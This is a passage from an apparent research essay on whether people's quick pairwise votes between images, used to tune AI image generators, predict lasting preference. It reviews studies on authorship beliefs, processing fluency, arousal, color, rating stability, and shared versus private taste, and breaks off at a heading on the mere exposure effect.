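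The Coca‑Cola Company blames New Coke's failure on customers' bond with the original, which the taste tests didn't show. Tests after the launch support this. New Coke still beat Pepsi in blind tests, but Pepsi won overwhelmingly when tasters knew the brands. The drinks were the same in both tests, so the reversal must have come from what people knew or believed about them. Kohavi notes that the company's earlier research had detected some of the backlash but underestimated its strength.

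Customers were also losing something they already had, which doesn't happen when people taste two samples. This loss has little bearing on image generators, because a new picture usually doesn't replace one that people are attached to.

New Coke shows that a large and apparently accurate set of comparisons can fail to predict whether people will accept a product when they encounter it under other conditions. It is weak evidence that a quickly formed liking fades, because the known results don't show that people tired of the taste.

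### Belief about who made a picture

People's beliefs about a picture's origin may matter in a similar way. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people looked at 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and said whether a human had made each one. The average respondent got about 61% right. At the end, respondents were asked to name their favorite.

The analysis covers the 9,152 people who named a favorite and had also judged its origin. They judged their favorite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while people with other favorites judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for how often each person answered "human" and how human-made each picture looked to people in general, people who had chosen a picture as their favorite were still 22.1 percentage points more likely to answer "human" for it than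 people who had not.

Recognizing famous human paintings doesn't explain the difference, which was 21.8 points for AI-made favorites and 22.4 for human-made ones. It was just as large among people who had seen none of the pictures before. AI-made pictures also made up 55.6% of favorites, slightly more than their share of the test.

It is unclear whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Some other impression, such as a sense that the details are intentional, could lead to both answers, or people may want their answers to be consistent. In the picture test, respondents named a favorite only after judging every picture's origin, so they could have chosen from those they had already decided were made by people.

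Chen and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 230 people rated each poem's quality before guessing whether a human or an AI wrote it. Each extra point on the seven-point quality scale was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of answering "human," even though people rated the AI poems higher on average (5.30, against 4.18 for the human poems). Asking for the rating first doesn't show which judgment influenced the other, because readers may have formed a belief about the author while reading.

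The same experiment gives some direct evidence that belief about authorship affects liking. Other participants read the poems with either an author's name or a label saying that an AI program had written them. The poems with an author's name scored 0.81 points higher. Part of the difference may come from the poets' reputations, since the name told readers that a known poet, not just a human, had written the poem.

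The link between liking and belief may also depend on the audience. In the picture test, it was strongest among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, at 24.8 points, and fell to 16.6 points among those with the highest. The test ran on a single blog, and its organizer had removed AI images with obvious defects.

When voters know that both images are AI-generated, they believe the same thing about each one's origin, so that belief should have little effect on which image wins. Beliefs about origin can still affect later viewers, because some generated images pass for human work much more easily than others. Among people who had chosen other favorites, 83% thought a human had made *Paris Scene* and only 9% thought so of *Ancient Gate*, though both were AI-generated. If people like an image more when they think a human made it, *Paris Scene* would benefit more when viewers don't know its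 origin, and could lose that benefit when they find out. Votes by people who already know that both images are generated would not measure this gain or loss.

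## What decides a quick choice: visible faults, ease of processing and arousal

When voters know that both pictures are AI-generated, their choice depends mostly on how the pictures look and how well they fit the prompt. The best argument for trusting such choices is that many of them are based on mistakes, such as malformed hands, that would still be mistakes however many times the voter looked.

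### Faults and other attributes

In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) studied which attributes correlate with winning a comparison. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images that 14 open generators made from the same prompts. They judged each pair overall on a five-point scale, from the first image being significantly better to the second being significantly better, and also compared the two images on six attributes.

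| Attribute | What raters compared |
|---|---|
| Aesthetics | Which image is "aesthetically better" |
| Artifacts | Stray sparkles and unrendered patches, not counting deformed objects |
| Anatomy | Correct shapes of bodies and objects, with nothing deformed or missing |
| Composition | The number and location of things in the prompt |
| Style | Details of style and color |
| Object adherence | Presence of the relevant objects from the prompt |

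The overall judgment correlated strongly with every attribute except object adherence. Parthasarathy and colleagues suggest that people may care relatively little about whether an image has the right objects. Or most of the generators may usually have drawn the right objects, leaving little difference to judge.

The results for anatomy and artifacts support the case for the votes, but the correlations can't show how many choices the faults decided. The same person made all seven judgments of a pair, so someone who liked an image overall may have rated it higher on everything else. "Aesthetically better" also means nearly the same as "better overall." AI researchers may be unusually alert to faults, although college students who rated a subset of the data gave fairly similar answers, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute.

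People also miss faults. In a separate test, the team rendered human bodies from a 3D model, half of them with joints in abnormal positions. A human evaluator classified 78.2% of the bodies correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. A fault that a voter overlooks in a few seconds may become obvious to someone who sees the picture every day, so that person can judge it more harshly than the voter did.

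The argument from faults also gets weaker as generators improve. The 2025 comparison included old models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which make many visible mistakes. If newer generators make fewer, other differences must decide more of the votes. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* removed pairs with severe artifacts and showed the rest to 30 participants. On average, participants still reported high confidence in 28 of their 60 choices and low confidence in only about 10, so people evidently don't need an obvious defect to feel sure which picture they prefer.

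### How ease turns into liking

Processing fluency may be one of these other differences. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman propose in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004) that the more easily people can process something, the more they like it.

Their account starts with features that make perception easier. A symmetrical shape contains less information than an asymmetrical one, because one half repeats the other. Strong contrast separates a figure from its background, and clear outlines make the figure quicker to recognize. A typical face or chair matches what the viewer already knows. A sharp, centered portrait of an average-looking face against a plain dark wall would have all these advantages.

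Ease of processing feels slightly good. Sensors on the face pick up more activity in the smiling muscle within three seconds of an easy picture appearing, several seconds before the viewer gives any opinion. Ease may feel good because it suggests that recognition is going well, or that the thing is familiar and therefore unlikely to be harmful. *Sounds easy, looks nice*, a study of whether easy sounds increase liking for objects, suggests that ease evolved to feel good because detecting important things quickly helped animals survive.

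Finally, the viewer takes this good feeling as a reaction to the picture. Winkielman and Fazendeiro tested this step in an experiment that Reber and colleagues describe. Participants saw a word before each picture and liked the picture more if the word was related, such as "key" before a lock. The effect disappeared for participants who were told that background music might affect their feelings about the pictures. It remained for those who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind. People therefore seem to rely on the feeling that ease produces, and to discount it when they have another explanation.

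In *Do I really feel it?*, Forster, Fabi and Leder (2015) produced a similar effect with false information. They showed people line drawings with fake readings of their skin conductance, which supposedly reflected how easily they were processing each drawing. People liked drawings more when the reading indicated high ease. A voter comparing two generated images has no music or meter to attribute a pleasant feeling to, and so has little reason to separate that feeling from the merits of the picture.

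Ease of processing and the features that cause it usually occur together, so it is hard to tell which one people like. Reber and Schwarz separated the two by showing circles with high or low contrast against the background for 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 seconds. High contrast increased liking at short exposures but made no difference at 10 seconds. If people liked contrast for its own sake, they should still have preferred it at 10 seconds, when they could see it best. The fluency explanation is that even a low-contrast circle is easy to see after 10 seconds.

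Voters usually look at each image only briefly. Participants in the eye-tracking study took 11 seconds per choice on average, but looked at the chosen image for only 2.3 seconds and the other for 2.1. Much of the remaining time presumably went to reading the prompt. An advantage that disappears after 10 seconds of viewing could therefore still decide a vote. The advantage might last longer for a detailed scene than for a circle, because there is more to take in.

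Some evidence also suggests that liking based on ease doesn't carry over well to other situations. In *Three minutes to change preferences* (McKean, Flavell and colleagues, 2020), people played a three-minute game in which they tried to touch grapes on a screen before they vanished. Grapes of one color disappeared at a rate of one every 233 milliseconds, and grapes of the other color at one every 100 milliseconds. Immediately afterward, players preferred the color that was easier to catch. In a second experiment, which used drinks, people rated real drinks in another room after a 20-minute wait, and ease alone no longer had a detectable effect.

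McKean and colleagues changed the delay, the room and the objects together, so it isn't clear which change mattered. The ease of processing also came from the game, not from the grapes or drinks themselves. A symmetrical picture is itself easy to process, so its advantage could return each time someone looks at it.

Reber and colleagues define beauty as immediate pleasure without any reasoning, and explicitly separate it from aesthetic value. A painting can have either one without the other. So even if fluency explained every vote, the winning pictures wouldn't necessarily be better art.

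### Why people also like difficult pictures

People usually don't prefer a single line to a pattern of lines, as they would if only ease of processing mattered. Reber and colleagues offer several explanations. A complex picture may be harder to see but easier to understand because it gives the viewer more meaning. A picture that looks difficult but turns out to be easy may give extra pleasure because the ease is unexpected. Training may also matter. People without art training tend to prefer simple, symmetrical designs, while people with training prefer complex, asymmetrical ones, possibly because practice has made such designs easier for them to process.

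These replies are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. If a simple picture wins, ease explains it, and if a complex one wins, there may have been some less visible source of ease. Reber and colleagues recognize this problem and say researchers should measure ease directly, for example by recognition speed, instead of assuming that simple things are easy to process.

*Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) divides liking into pleasure and interest. In its model, a viewer first reacts automatically, and pictures that are easier to process give more pleasure at this stage. Some viewers then look more deliberately. They find a difficult picture interesting if their effort makes it easier to understand, and confusing if it doesn't. A picture that leaves nothing to work out may be pleasant but boring.

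This could explain why some studies find that people like easy pictures and others find that they like difficult ones. Most studies ask only about liking, which can come from either pleasure or interest. In experiments with abstract art, Graf and Landwehr used pictures at three levels of ease, encouraged either automatic or deliberate viewing, and measured pleasure and interest separately. *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* reports further support for the model from people's descriptions of their experience and from measurements of their bodily responses.

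A vote doesn't distinguish pleasure from interest either. Someone who decides after two seconds with each image has little time to work anything out, so quick votes probably favor pleasure. Developers try to capture both. The checklist in Xu and colleagues' *VisionReward* covers symmetry and clarity, but also whether an image is "rich" and "not monotonous." But an annotator's quick impression of richness may differ from how interesting the picture is after several viewings.

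More deliberation doesn't always lead to a better choice. Reber and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which people chose posters to take home. Those who had to explain why they liked a poster before choosing were later less pleased with their choice than those who relied on gut feeling. So if a developer asked voters to justify every vote, the votes might be worse at predicting what people enjoy living with.

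### Arousal and the inverted U

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne gave an older explanation, based on arousal, for why people like some complexity. He argued that complex pictures are more stimulating than simple ones and that people prefer moderate stimulation. Liking should therefore rise with complexity up to a point and then fall, forming an upside-down U on a graph. A picture of a blank wall would be dull, one of a street market might be enjoyable, and one crammed with thousands of tiny figures might be too much.

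In Berlyne's account, the best level also depends on the viewer. Highly aroused people look for certainty, while those with low arousal want more stimulation. If this is right, the setting of a vote could affect its result. An annotator bored after hundreds of comparisons might choose a more exciting picture than they would want on their bedroom wall.

Forsythe, Street and Helmy (2016), in *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings*, describe the support for Berlyne's theory as mixed. One problem is that the theory doesn't predict where liking will peak, so if liking keeps rising with complexity across a set of pictures, a supporter can say that none was complex enough to pass the peak. Earlier work by Forsythe and others also suggests that beauty and complexity have a much more linear relationship once researchers control for familiarity.

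Measuring complexity is difficult too. People rate nonsense shapes as less complex once they are familiar with them, so their ratings partly reflect familiarity. Forsythe and colleagues prefer the size of a compressed image file, because a picture with few elements or a lot of repetition takes less data to store. GIF file size correlated at 0.78 with people's complexity ratings for a set of 260 line drawings. This measure is more consistent than human ratings, but it gives random speckles a high complexity score even though most viewers would find little in them to explore.

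Even a clear inverted U wouldn't show that arousal was the cause, because ease of processing can produce the same curve. Reber and colleagues suggest that when a picture is very simple, viewers can tell why it is easy to process and discount the feeling of ease. Very complex pictures are too hard to process to give that feeling. Pictures in between are easy enough to be pleasant, but not so obviously easy that viewers discount the feeling.

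Another experiment with circles helps separate ease from general excitement. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz asked some people how pretty the circles were and others how ugly they were. People judged high-contrast circles prettier and less ugly, which suggests that ease produces a specifically positive feeling. If high contrast had merely excited people, it might have made their answers stronger in both groups.

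There is little direct evidence about how arousal affects choices between generated images. In the eye-tracking study, the image people looked at first didn't predict which one they chose, which suggests that exciting pictures don't win simply by catching the eye. Participants divided their gaze about evenly until roughly one second before responding, then shifted toward the image they were about to choose, which received about 80% of their image viewing by the moment of the decision. But the study didn't measure arousal, and an exciting picture could still win after a careful comparison. All the pictures also showed realistic scenes, such as everyday objects and activities, so few pairs may have differed greatly in how exciting they were.

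### Strong colors

Color intensity has a better-documented link with preference. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used votes from 20 people who compared versions of ten scenes in a dark room. Seven methods of converting high-dynamic-range images, which record a very wide range of brightness, each produced one version of every scene. The observers judged which version in each pair had more contrast, which was more colorful and which they preferred.

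After converting the votes to scores with Thurstone's law, Mehmood and colleagues found that overall preference depended more on colorfulness than on contrast. Both images in each pair had the same subject and composition, so these can't explain the result. But some conversion methods may have washed out the original scene, in which case people may have preferred the more colorful versions because they looked closer to normal rather than because their colors were exaggerated.

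In *Too Vivid to Be Real?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that people's ratings often favor exaggerated color and contrast. They found that most generators make images with more saturation and contrast than real photographs, even when prompted for realism. They attribute this partly to human ratings and to reward models trained on preferences. The finding is consistent with a taste for vivid pictures, but generators can also oversaturate images for technical reasons.

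One such reason is the guidance scale. At each step, the generator predicts the noise in the image once with the prompt and once without it, and multiplies the difference by the guidance scale. A high value brings the image closer to the prompt but often oversaturates the colors, while a low value can leave them faded. Voters may therefore prefer high-guidance images because they match the prompt more closely, whereas Kirstain and colleagues suspected that voters preferred them for their vividness. To separate the two explanations, researchers could change only the saturation of a finished image and ask people to vote again.

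People can recognize unnatural color when asked about it. In a study by Fang and colleagues, trained annotators rated 6,690 images for color realism and related qualities such as saturation and lighting. Three annotators rated each image independently, and their ratings agreed closely (average correlation above 0.85). Someone may therefore prefer a vivid sunset while knowing it doesn't look real.

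### From a glimpse to three seconds

*Face Attractiveness versus Artistic Beauty in Art Portraits* (Schulz and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017) tested how first impressions change with a longer look. Sixty students, in three groups of 20, viewed sets of 100 images. Each image first appeared for 0.05 seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern to prevent an afterimage. In a later round, the students saw the same images for three seconds each. One group rated the beauty of painted portraits based on composition, style and use of color, and another rated how attractive the people in them were.

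Average ratings after the two exposures correlated at 0.92 for attractiveness but only 0.57 for beauty. Schulz and Hayn-Leichsenring conclude that ratings made after a glimpse predict later judgments of attractiveness better than those of artistic beauty. They suggest that people perceive attractiveness fairly directly but need more thought to appreciate a painting.

However, the correlations compare students' average ratings, not the ratings of individual portraits. The reported test of the difference between the two correlations is also consistent with about 20 data points per correlation, not 100. A correlation of 0.92 therefore means that students who gave higher ratings after a glimpse also tended to give higher ratings after three seconds. It doesn't show whether the same portraits were rated highest both times, which is what matters for a vote. An earlier experiment by Locher and colleagues,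 cited in the paper, found a high correlation between how pleasing people found artworks after 0.1 seconds and after unlimited viewing.

The average ratings also changed in different directions. The scale ran from 0 to 1.

| What students rated | After 0.05 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Liking of landscape photographs | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| Attractiveness of faces in photographs | 0.491 | 0.443 |
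| Attractiveness of people in painted portraits | 0.456 | 0.432 |
| Beauty of painted portraits | 0.429 | 0.460 |

The falls for photographs were clearly significant. For paintings, the smaller fall in attractiveness was borderline and the rise in beauty could have been chance, although the two changes differed significantly from each other. A longer look may reveal wrinkles and blemishes in a face, and may give people time to understand a painting's style and composition. But the three-second round always came second, so students were seeing every image again and may have been getting tired of the task.

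If longer viewing lowers every photograph's rating by about the same amount, the same photographs will still win when compared with each other. The results matter more for comparisons between different kinds of picture. Ratings of landscape photographs fell while those of landscape paintings tended to rise, so a photograph that narrowly wins at a glance might lose to a painting after three seconds. This is only suggestive, because different students rated the two sets and nobody compared them directly.

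Voters in the eye-tracking study looked at each image for about two seconds, which is much closer to the longer exposure in Schulz and Hayn-Leichsenring's experiment than to the shorter one. Their experiment therefore mainly covers changes that happen before a typical vote, and provides little evidence about what happens after months of living with a picture.

In a second experiment, 40 other students rated average portraits after seeing either highly rated or poorly rated ones. They rated the average portraits lower after the highly rated ones, by 0.049 for beauty and 0.069 for attractiveness. These differences are at least as large as the changes the longer look caused. A voter's previous few images could therefore influence the next choice.

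A face's attractiveness may particularly influence quick votes, because people can judge it at a glance. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that reward models trained on people's votes favor attractive faces.

### Which influences are likely to last

None of these experiments followed people's choices for months, so any sorting of the influences is partly a judgment about how they work.

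| Influence on the vote | Likely course | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed bodies and artifacts | Lasts, and may grow | The fault stays in the picture, and later viewers may notice faults that voters missed |
| Failure to match the prompt | Depends on the viewer | It may keep bothering the person who wrote the prompt, but other viewers may never know |
| Quick recognition due to strong contrast | Fades | In the circle experiment, the advantage was gone at 10 seconds |
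| Surprise at how easy a picture is | Fades | The viewer learns what to expect |
| Contrast with the images just before | Fades | Later viewers see the picture in other company |
| Symmetry and typicality | Unknown | They make every viewing easy, but may leave little to discover |
| Interest in a difficult picture | Unknown | It can grow with understanding or end in confusion |
| Excitement and strong color | Unknown | Later viewers may want a different level of stimulation |
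| Attractive faces | Unknown | Ratings fell slightly within seconds, but an attractive face may remain pleasant to look at |

A feature can also belong in more than one row. A sharp picture is easier to recognize than a blurred one, and this advantage should shrink once the viewer has worked out what the blurred one shows. But the sharp picture also contains details that the blurred one lacks, and those remain on later viewings. We therefore can't predict whether voters' preference for sharp images will last just from knowing that they have it.

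## How far people agree with each other and with themselves

Testing whether a person's preference lasts requires asking them again in a later session, which few experiments on pictures do. Kattner and Gast's participants, for example, rated the paintings twice, but within a single session. Agreement between people also matters, because a tuned generator serves many people whose preferences were never collected.

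### The same pictures two weeks later

In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan*, Pugach, Leder and Graham (2017) had 76 people aged 3 to 99 rank pictures from least to most favorite, and rank them again two weeks later. The pictures came in four sets of eight: painted landscapes, photographs of the same places, painted portraits, and photographs of the same people. Participants had no time limit and did not know they would repeat the ranking.

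The table shows how many places the average picture moved between the two sessions.

| Age group | People | Average change in places |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 13 | 2.06 |
| 7–9 | 9 | 1.20 |
| 11–16 | 11 | 1.32 |
| 20–22 | 16 | 1.07 |
| 30 and over (average age 41) | 12 | 1.21 |
| Older adults (average age 74) | 15 | 1.69 |
| Random rankings | – | 2.63 |

Stability therefore follows an inverted U with age, although the four middle groups did not differ reliably from each other. Pugach and colleagues suggest that consistent taste depends on cognitive control, the ability to adapt one's thinking to the situation, which also peaks in early adulthood. The pattern could also arise because the youngest children did not fully understand the task, or because the older adults lived in Vienna while everyone else lived in the United States. The middle of the table matters most for preference datasets,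 because most HPDv3 annotators were young adults.

Even the steadiest group moved the average picture by more than one place, and Pugach and colleagues conclude that taste is rather unstable at every age. The instability seems smaller when measured by pairwise votes. Someone who swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on moves every picture by one place but reverses only 4 of the 28 possible pairs. The undergraduates moved pictures by an average of 1.07 places, so they reversed between 15% and 30% of pairs, probably mostly pairs of pictures they liked about equally.

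The paper also gives an average rank correlation of only 0.27 between sessions, which is hard to reconcile with these shifts, the more direct measure. Across all ages, pictures moved 1.44 places on average, and a shift of that size would normally correspond to a correlation of about 0.65.

Memory doesn't seem to explain the stability people did show. In earlier studies that Pugach and colleagues review, people with Alzheimer's disease remembered the pictures much worse than healthy people of the same age did, but ranked most kinds of picture about as consistently. Only their rankings of face photographs were clearly less stable.

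### Noise around a steady taste

*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) reports what seems to be stronger evidence against steady taste. Thirty people in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. They also answered 35 questions about their preferences in a text chat with a language model. More than two weeks later, they rated 45 of the photographs again.

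For each person, Abe and colleagues trained a model on the interview and the person's first ratings of the other 255 photographs. It predicted the first ratings of the 45 test photographs with an average error of 0.549 points, compared with 0.561 for a simpler network that didn't use the interview. Both models came closer to the first ratings than people's own second ratings did, even after the researchers rounded the predictions to half points to make the comparison fair.

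This doesn't require anyone's taste to have changed. Suppose that a person's steady liking for a photograph is t, and that each rating adds some random noise, e:

first rating = t + e₁

second rating = t + e₂

If a person's two ratings are t + e₁ and t + e₂, where the noise terms are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, a model that predicts t exactly will miss the first rating by e₁, so its errors have a standard deviation of σ. The second rating misses the first by e₁ − e₂, which has a standard deviation of √2 σ, or 41% more. If the model's own error about t has a standard deviation of m, its total error has a standard deviation of √(σ² + m²), so it predicts the first rating more accurately than the second rating does whenever m is less than σ.

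Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, make the same adjustment in a different experiment. They divide the spread between people's repeated ratings by √2 to estimate the noise in one rating.

The result is also compatible with a real change in people's tastes. The model was trained on first-session ratings, so it would still predict that session well if tastes had shifted afterward. Before rating the photographs again, participants had also studied five other people's ratings and tried to predict more of those people's ratings, which could have changed their own standards.

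With only two sessions, researchers can't tell whether people's ratings differ because of noise or because their taste changed, but with a third they could. Ratings from the first and third sessions should differ more than those from the first and second if taste drifts, but not if ratings vary only because of noise.

Comparing studies with different delays gives only a rough idea of how people's agreement with themselves changes over time. In Brielmann and Pelli's experiment, 59 people rated the beauty of everyday photographs twice in one sitting, and the two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.88. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, found correlations of 0.80 for faces and 0.71 for abstract paintings after a week. In an older experiment that Pugach and colleagues cite, nine adults judged rectangles about five months apart, and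 their correlations averaged 0.6 to 0.7.

The correlations fall as the delay grows. This could be because some tastes changed, but the studies also used very different stimuli, and people who rate a photograph twice in one sitting may remember their first answer. The figures do suggest that much of the inconsistency is already present after a few minutes, before tastes have had long to change.

### Why group averages are so steady

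Averages over many people are far more repeatable than any one person's ratings. In their main study, Brielmann and Pelli collected beauty ratings of 900 photographs from 757 people online. When they randomly split each photograph's raters into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, while two individuals' ratings correlated at only about 0.40. The 59 people who rated photographs twice took part about a year later, and their average ratings for 90 of the photographs correlated at 0.89 with those from the main study.

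A standard formula connects these levels of agreement. If two people's ratings correlate at r on average, the reliability of an average over n people is

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the experiment by Leder and colleagues, two people's ratings of abstract paintings correlated at about 0.2, and each group had about 47 people. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.92 for a group's average rating, which matches the figure they report. With a thousand people the reliability would be 0.996, though any two of them would still agree just as little. Averaging mostly cancels noise and personal taste, which differ from person to person, and leaves whatever the raters have in common.

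High reliability for group scores is therefore weak evidence about individuals. The correlation of 0.89 shows that two groups of people, recruited in the same way, have similar first impressions. It doesn't show that the original raters still felt the same after a year, because the later ratings came from a different sample.

### Shared and private taste

When two people disagree about a picture, one of them may have rated it carelessly, or they may have different tastes. In 2006 the psychologist Hönekopp used a method for telling these apart, which Leder and colleagues describe and apply. Everyone rates the same pictures twice. If some pictures get higher ratings from everyone, that variation reflects shared taste. If a person rates a particular picture higher than others do, and does so both times, that reflects private taste. Variation that doesn't repeat is left over as error. The relative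 weight of private taste is then

private share = private variation / (private variation + shared variation)

Hönekopp found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to judgments of facial attractiveness. Leder and colleagues extended the comparison to art. They recruited 95 women to rate 100 male faces for attractiveness and 100 abstract paintings for liking, and then to rate them all again a week later. Half of the women followed their own taste, with these results:

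| Source of variation in ratings | Faces | Abstract paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 44.7% | 15.9% |
| Private taste | 25.7% | 46.5% |
| Some people rating everything higher than others do | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Differences between sessions | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Error | 18.2% | 22.6% |

The private share is 36% for faces and 74% for abstract paintings. If a tendency to rate everything high or low also counts as taste, the shares rise to 44% and 79%. Like the retest in Abe and colleagues' experiment, the error row combines momentary noise with any real change in how much a woman likes a particular picture.

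The other half of the women rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. This barely increased their agreement about the paintings, where the private share was still 68%, but for faces the share fell to 27%. In the experiment by Abe and colleagues, participants who tried to predict someone else's ratings also tended to err toward their own. If a developer told annotators to vote for what the public likes, their votes would probably still reflect a lot of private taste.

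Brielmann and Pelli attribute 19% of the variation in their beauty ratings to shared taste, 58% to personal taste and 23% to unrepeatable variation. These shares come from squared correlations, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. When two ratings both contain noise, the unsquared correlation between them estimates the share of variation they have in common. On that basis, shared taste would account for about 40% of the variation in ratings of everyday photographs and personal taste for a little under 50%, which puts such photographs between faces and abstract art.

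Other kinds of picture also fall between these extremes. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared several of them using the same approach. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reports that study's figures for agreement between people as 66% for faces, 29% for natural landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for visual art. The order is more informative than the exact percentages, since studies measure agreement in different ways. People were about equally consistent with themselves for every kind of picture, so noise in individual judgments alone doesn't explain the low agreement about art.

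Chamberlain also describes an earlier experiment by Vessel and Rubin, which used pairwise choices like those in a preference dataset. Agreement was 46% for real-world scenes and 20% for abstract images. According to *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns*, Vessel and Rubin explained the difference by suggesting that people like pictures mainly for what they mean. Most people find much the same meaning in a beach, but an abstract pattern reminds each viewer of something different.

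If that is right, votes on generated photographs of beaches and faces should reflect a good deal of shared taste, much more than votes on abstract or unusual pictures do. Hönekopp also warned that a set of similar pictures makes private taste look more important, because the pictures differ less in the qualities that everyone responds to. Two images from the same prompt are often very similar, so private taste may account for more of those votes than it does for judgments of varied sets of pictures.

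### Ten designers and four generators

These experiments mostly used amateurs and human-made pictures. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals agree about generated images. They hired ten graphic designers and split them into two groups of five. The designers judged posters, logos, flyers and similar work from four generators: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. For each prompt, a designer compared all six pairs of the four outputs without knowing which generator had made which.

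The dataset covers nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. One group judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, color harmony and typography quality. The other judged overall preference and whether the colors, layout and text matched the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues found modest agreement, measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two people rank everything identically and 0 on average when they rank at random. Adding 1 to τ and dividing by 2 gives the share of pairs that two people order the same way. For comparison, they drew samples of the same size (five people ranking four items) from existing data on food, films and photo-style generated images.

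| What people ranked | Average τ | Pairs that two people order the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Photo-style generated images, by quality | 0.302 | 65% |
| Designs, by whether the text matches the prompt | 0.224 | 61% |
| Films | 0.216 | 61% |
| Designs, by overall preference (two groups) | 0.159 and 0.163 | 58% |
| Types of sushi | 0.144 | 57% |
| Designs, by color harmony | 0.103 | 55% |

Designers agree about generated designs roughly as much as ordinary people agree about food and films, and less than people agree about photo-style images. They agreed most about whether the text was correct, which they could check against the prompt, and least about color harmony.

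Zhu and colleagues also tested nine ready-made automatic judges, including PickScore and HPSv2.1, a predecessor of the reward model in *HPSv3*. HPSv2.1 did best, matching the majority of the five designers on 54.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A small network that the team trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%.

Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling for imitating a single designer at 74.1%, the rate at which a designer agrees with the majority of a group of five. But each designer's own vote counts toward that majority, so five people choosing at random would still agree with it about 69% of the time. A fairer test compares each designer with the other four. The five designers were unanimous on 17% of pairs, split four to one on 36% and split three to two on 47%. From these figures, a designer would match the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting ties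 as half a match.

By that standard, the trained network predicts the group about as well as another designer would. The ready-made judges fall well short, and the best achieves less than half of the possible improvement over guessing. PickScore did far better on votes from Pick-a-Pic's users, so a reward model that works well for one set of voters and pictures can be nearly useless for another.

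### Noise or rival camps

Low agreement among the designers could mean that they chose almost at random, that they shared a weak preference obscured by noise, or that groups of them had different tastes. A developer would want to know which, because collecting more votes averages out noise around a shared preference but doesn't resolve differences in taste.

Random choice is the easiest possibility to rule out. On all nine criteria, agreement was far higher than random rankings would produce.

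Zhu and colleagues looked for camps by counting cycles in the majority vote, the group version of the circular triads that Kattner and Gast counted for individuals. For example, if three camps of equal size rank three designs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each camp is consistent, but one two-thirds majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Rival camps like these should make cycles more common than in random rankings, while a weak shared preference should make them rarer.

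When five people rank four designs at random, their rankings produce a cycle for about 21% of prompts. The designers' rankings produced cycles for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and on four criteria the rate was below chance by a statistically clear margin. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak preference, with individual noise added, and don't divide into groups with different preferences.

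The cycle test doesn't fully support this claim, because designers can split into camps without producing cycles. If three designers rank everything in one order and two rank everything in reverse, the majority follows the larger camp. Such a split would make the average τ negative, so the other measurements rule it out, but they don't rule out a milder split combined with a shared preference. In each group, one designer disagreed with the others on most criteria. With only five people in a group, it is impossible to tell whether that designer was careless or had a taste that many designers outside the group share.

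A more direct way to find camps is to check whether the same people agree with each other across many pictures. *Beauty in abstract paintings* reports such an analysis, in which participants were grouped by their beauty ratings and the number of clusters varied from three to seven. The same three clusters appeared each time, and their members seemed to like particular combinations of colors. This recurrence suggests that at least some of the clusters were real, although sorting methods always produce clusters. Camps may be more common for abstract paintings, where private taste is strong, than for designs that must follow a written brief.

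### What an average keeps and what it loses

Averaging the judgments of enough people gives a precise estimate of their shared taste, but how well that estimate predicts one person's preferences depends on the kind of picture. Suppose that a reward model learned the group's average perfectly and that tastes follow a normal distribution. Given the proportions of shared and individual taste that Leder and colleagues measured, the model would correctly predict a person's own steady preference about 79% of the time for two faces, but only about 67% of the time for two abstract paintings. Adding more voters would not improve either figure.

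An average can also describe a taste that hardly anyone has. In *Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder*, people judged patterns that ranged from a checkerboard to random squares, and from aligned lines to scattered ones. Most participants favored either the ordered patterns or the random ones. Averaging two such groups could suggest that people are nearly indifferent to order, when most of them care about it.

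Votes lose this information in much the same way. If every viewer would rate one picture 4 out of 7, and half of them would rate another picture 7 and the other half 1, both pictures average 4 and a vote between them splits evenly. A single score treats the two pictures as equally good, although half of the viewers love the second.

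## What repeated viewing does to liking

A vote usually records an early reaction, but someone who hangs the winning picture on a wall may see it thousands of times. Pugach and colleagues' retest doesn't cover this, because it added no viewings between the two rankings. Repeated viewing matters for preference tuning mainly if it makes people like some pictures more and others less.

### The mere exposure effect

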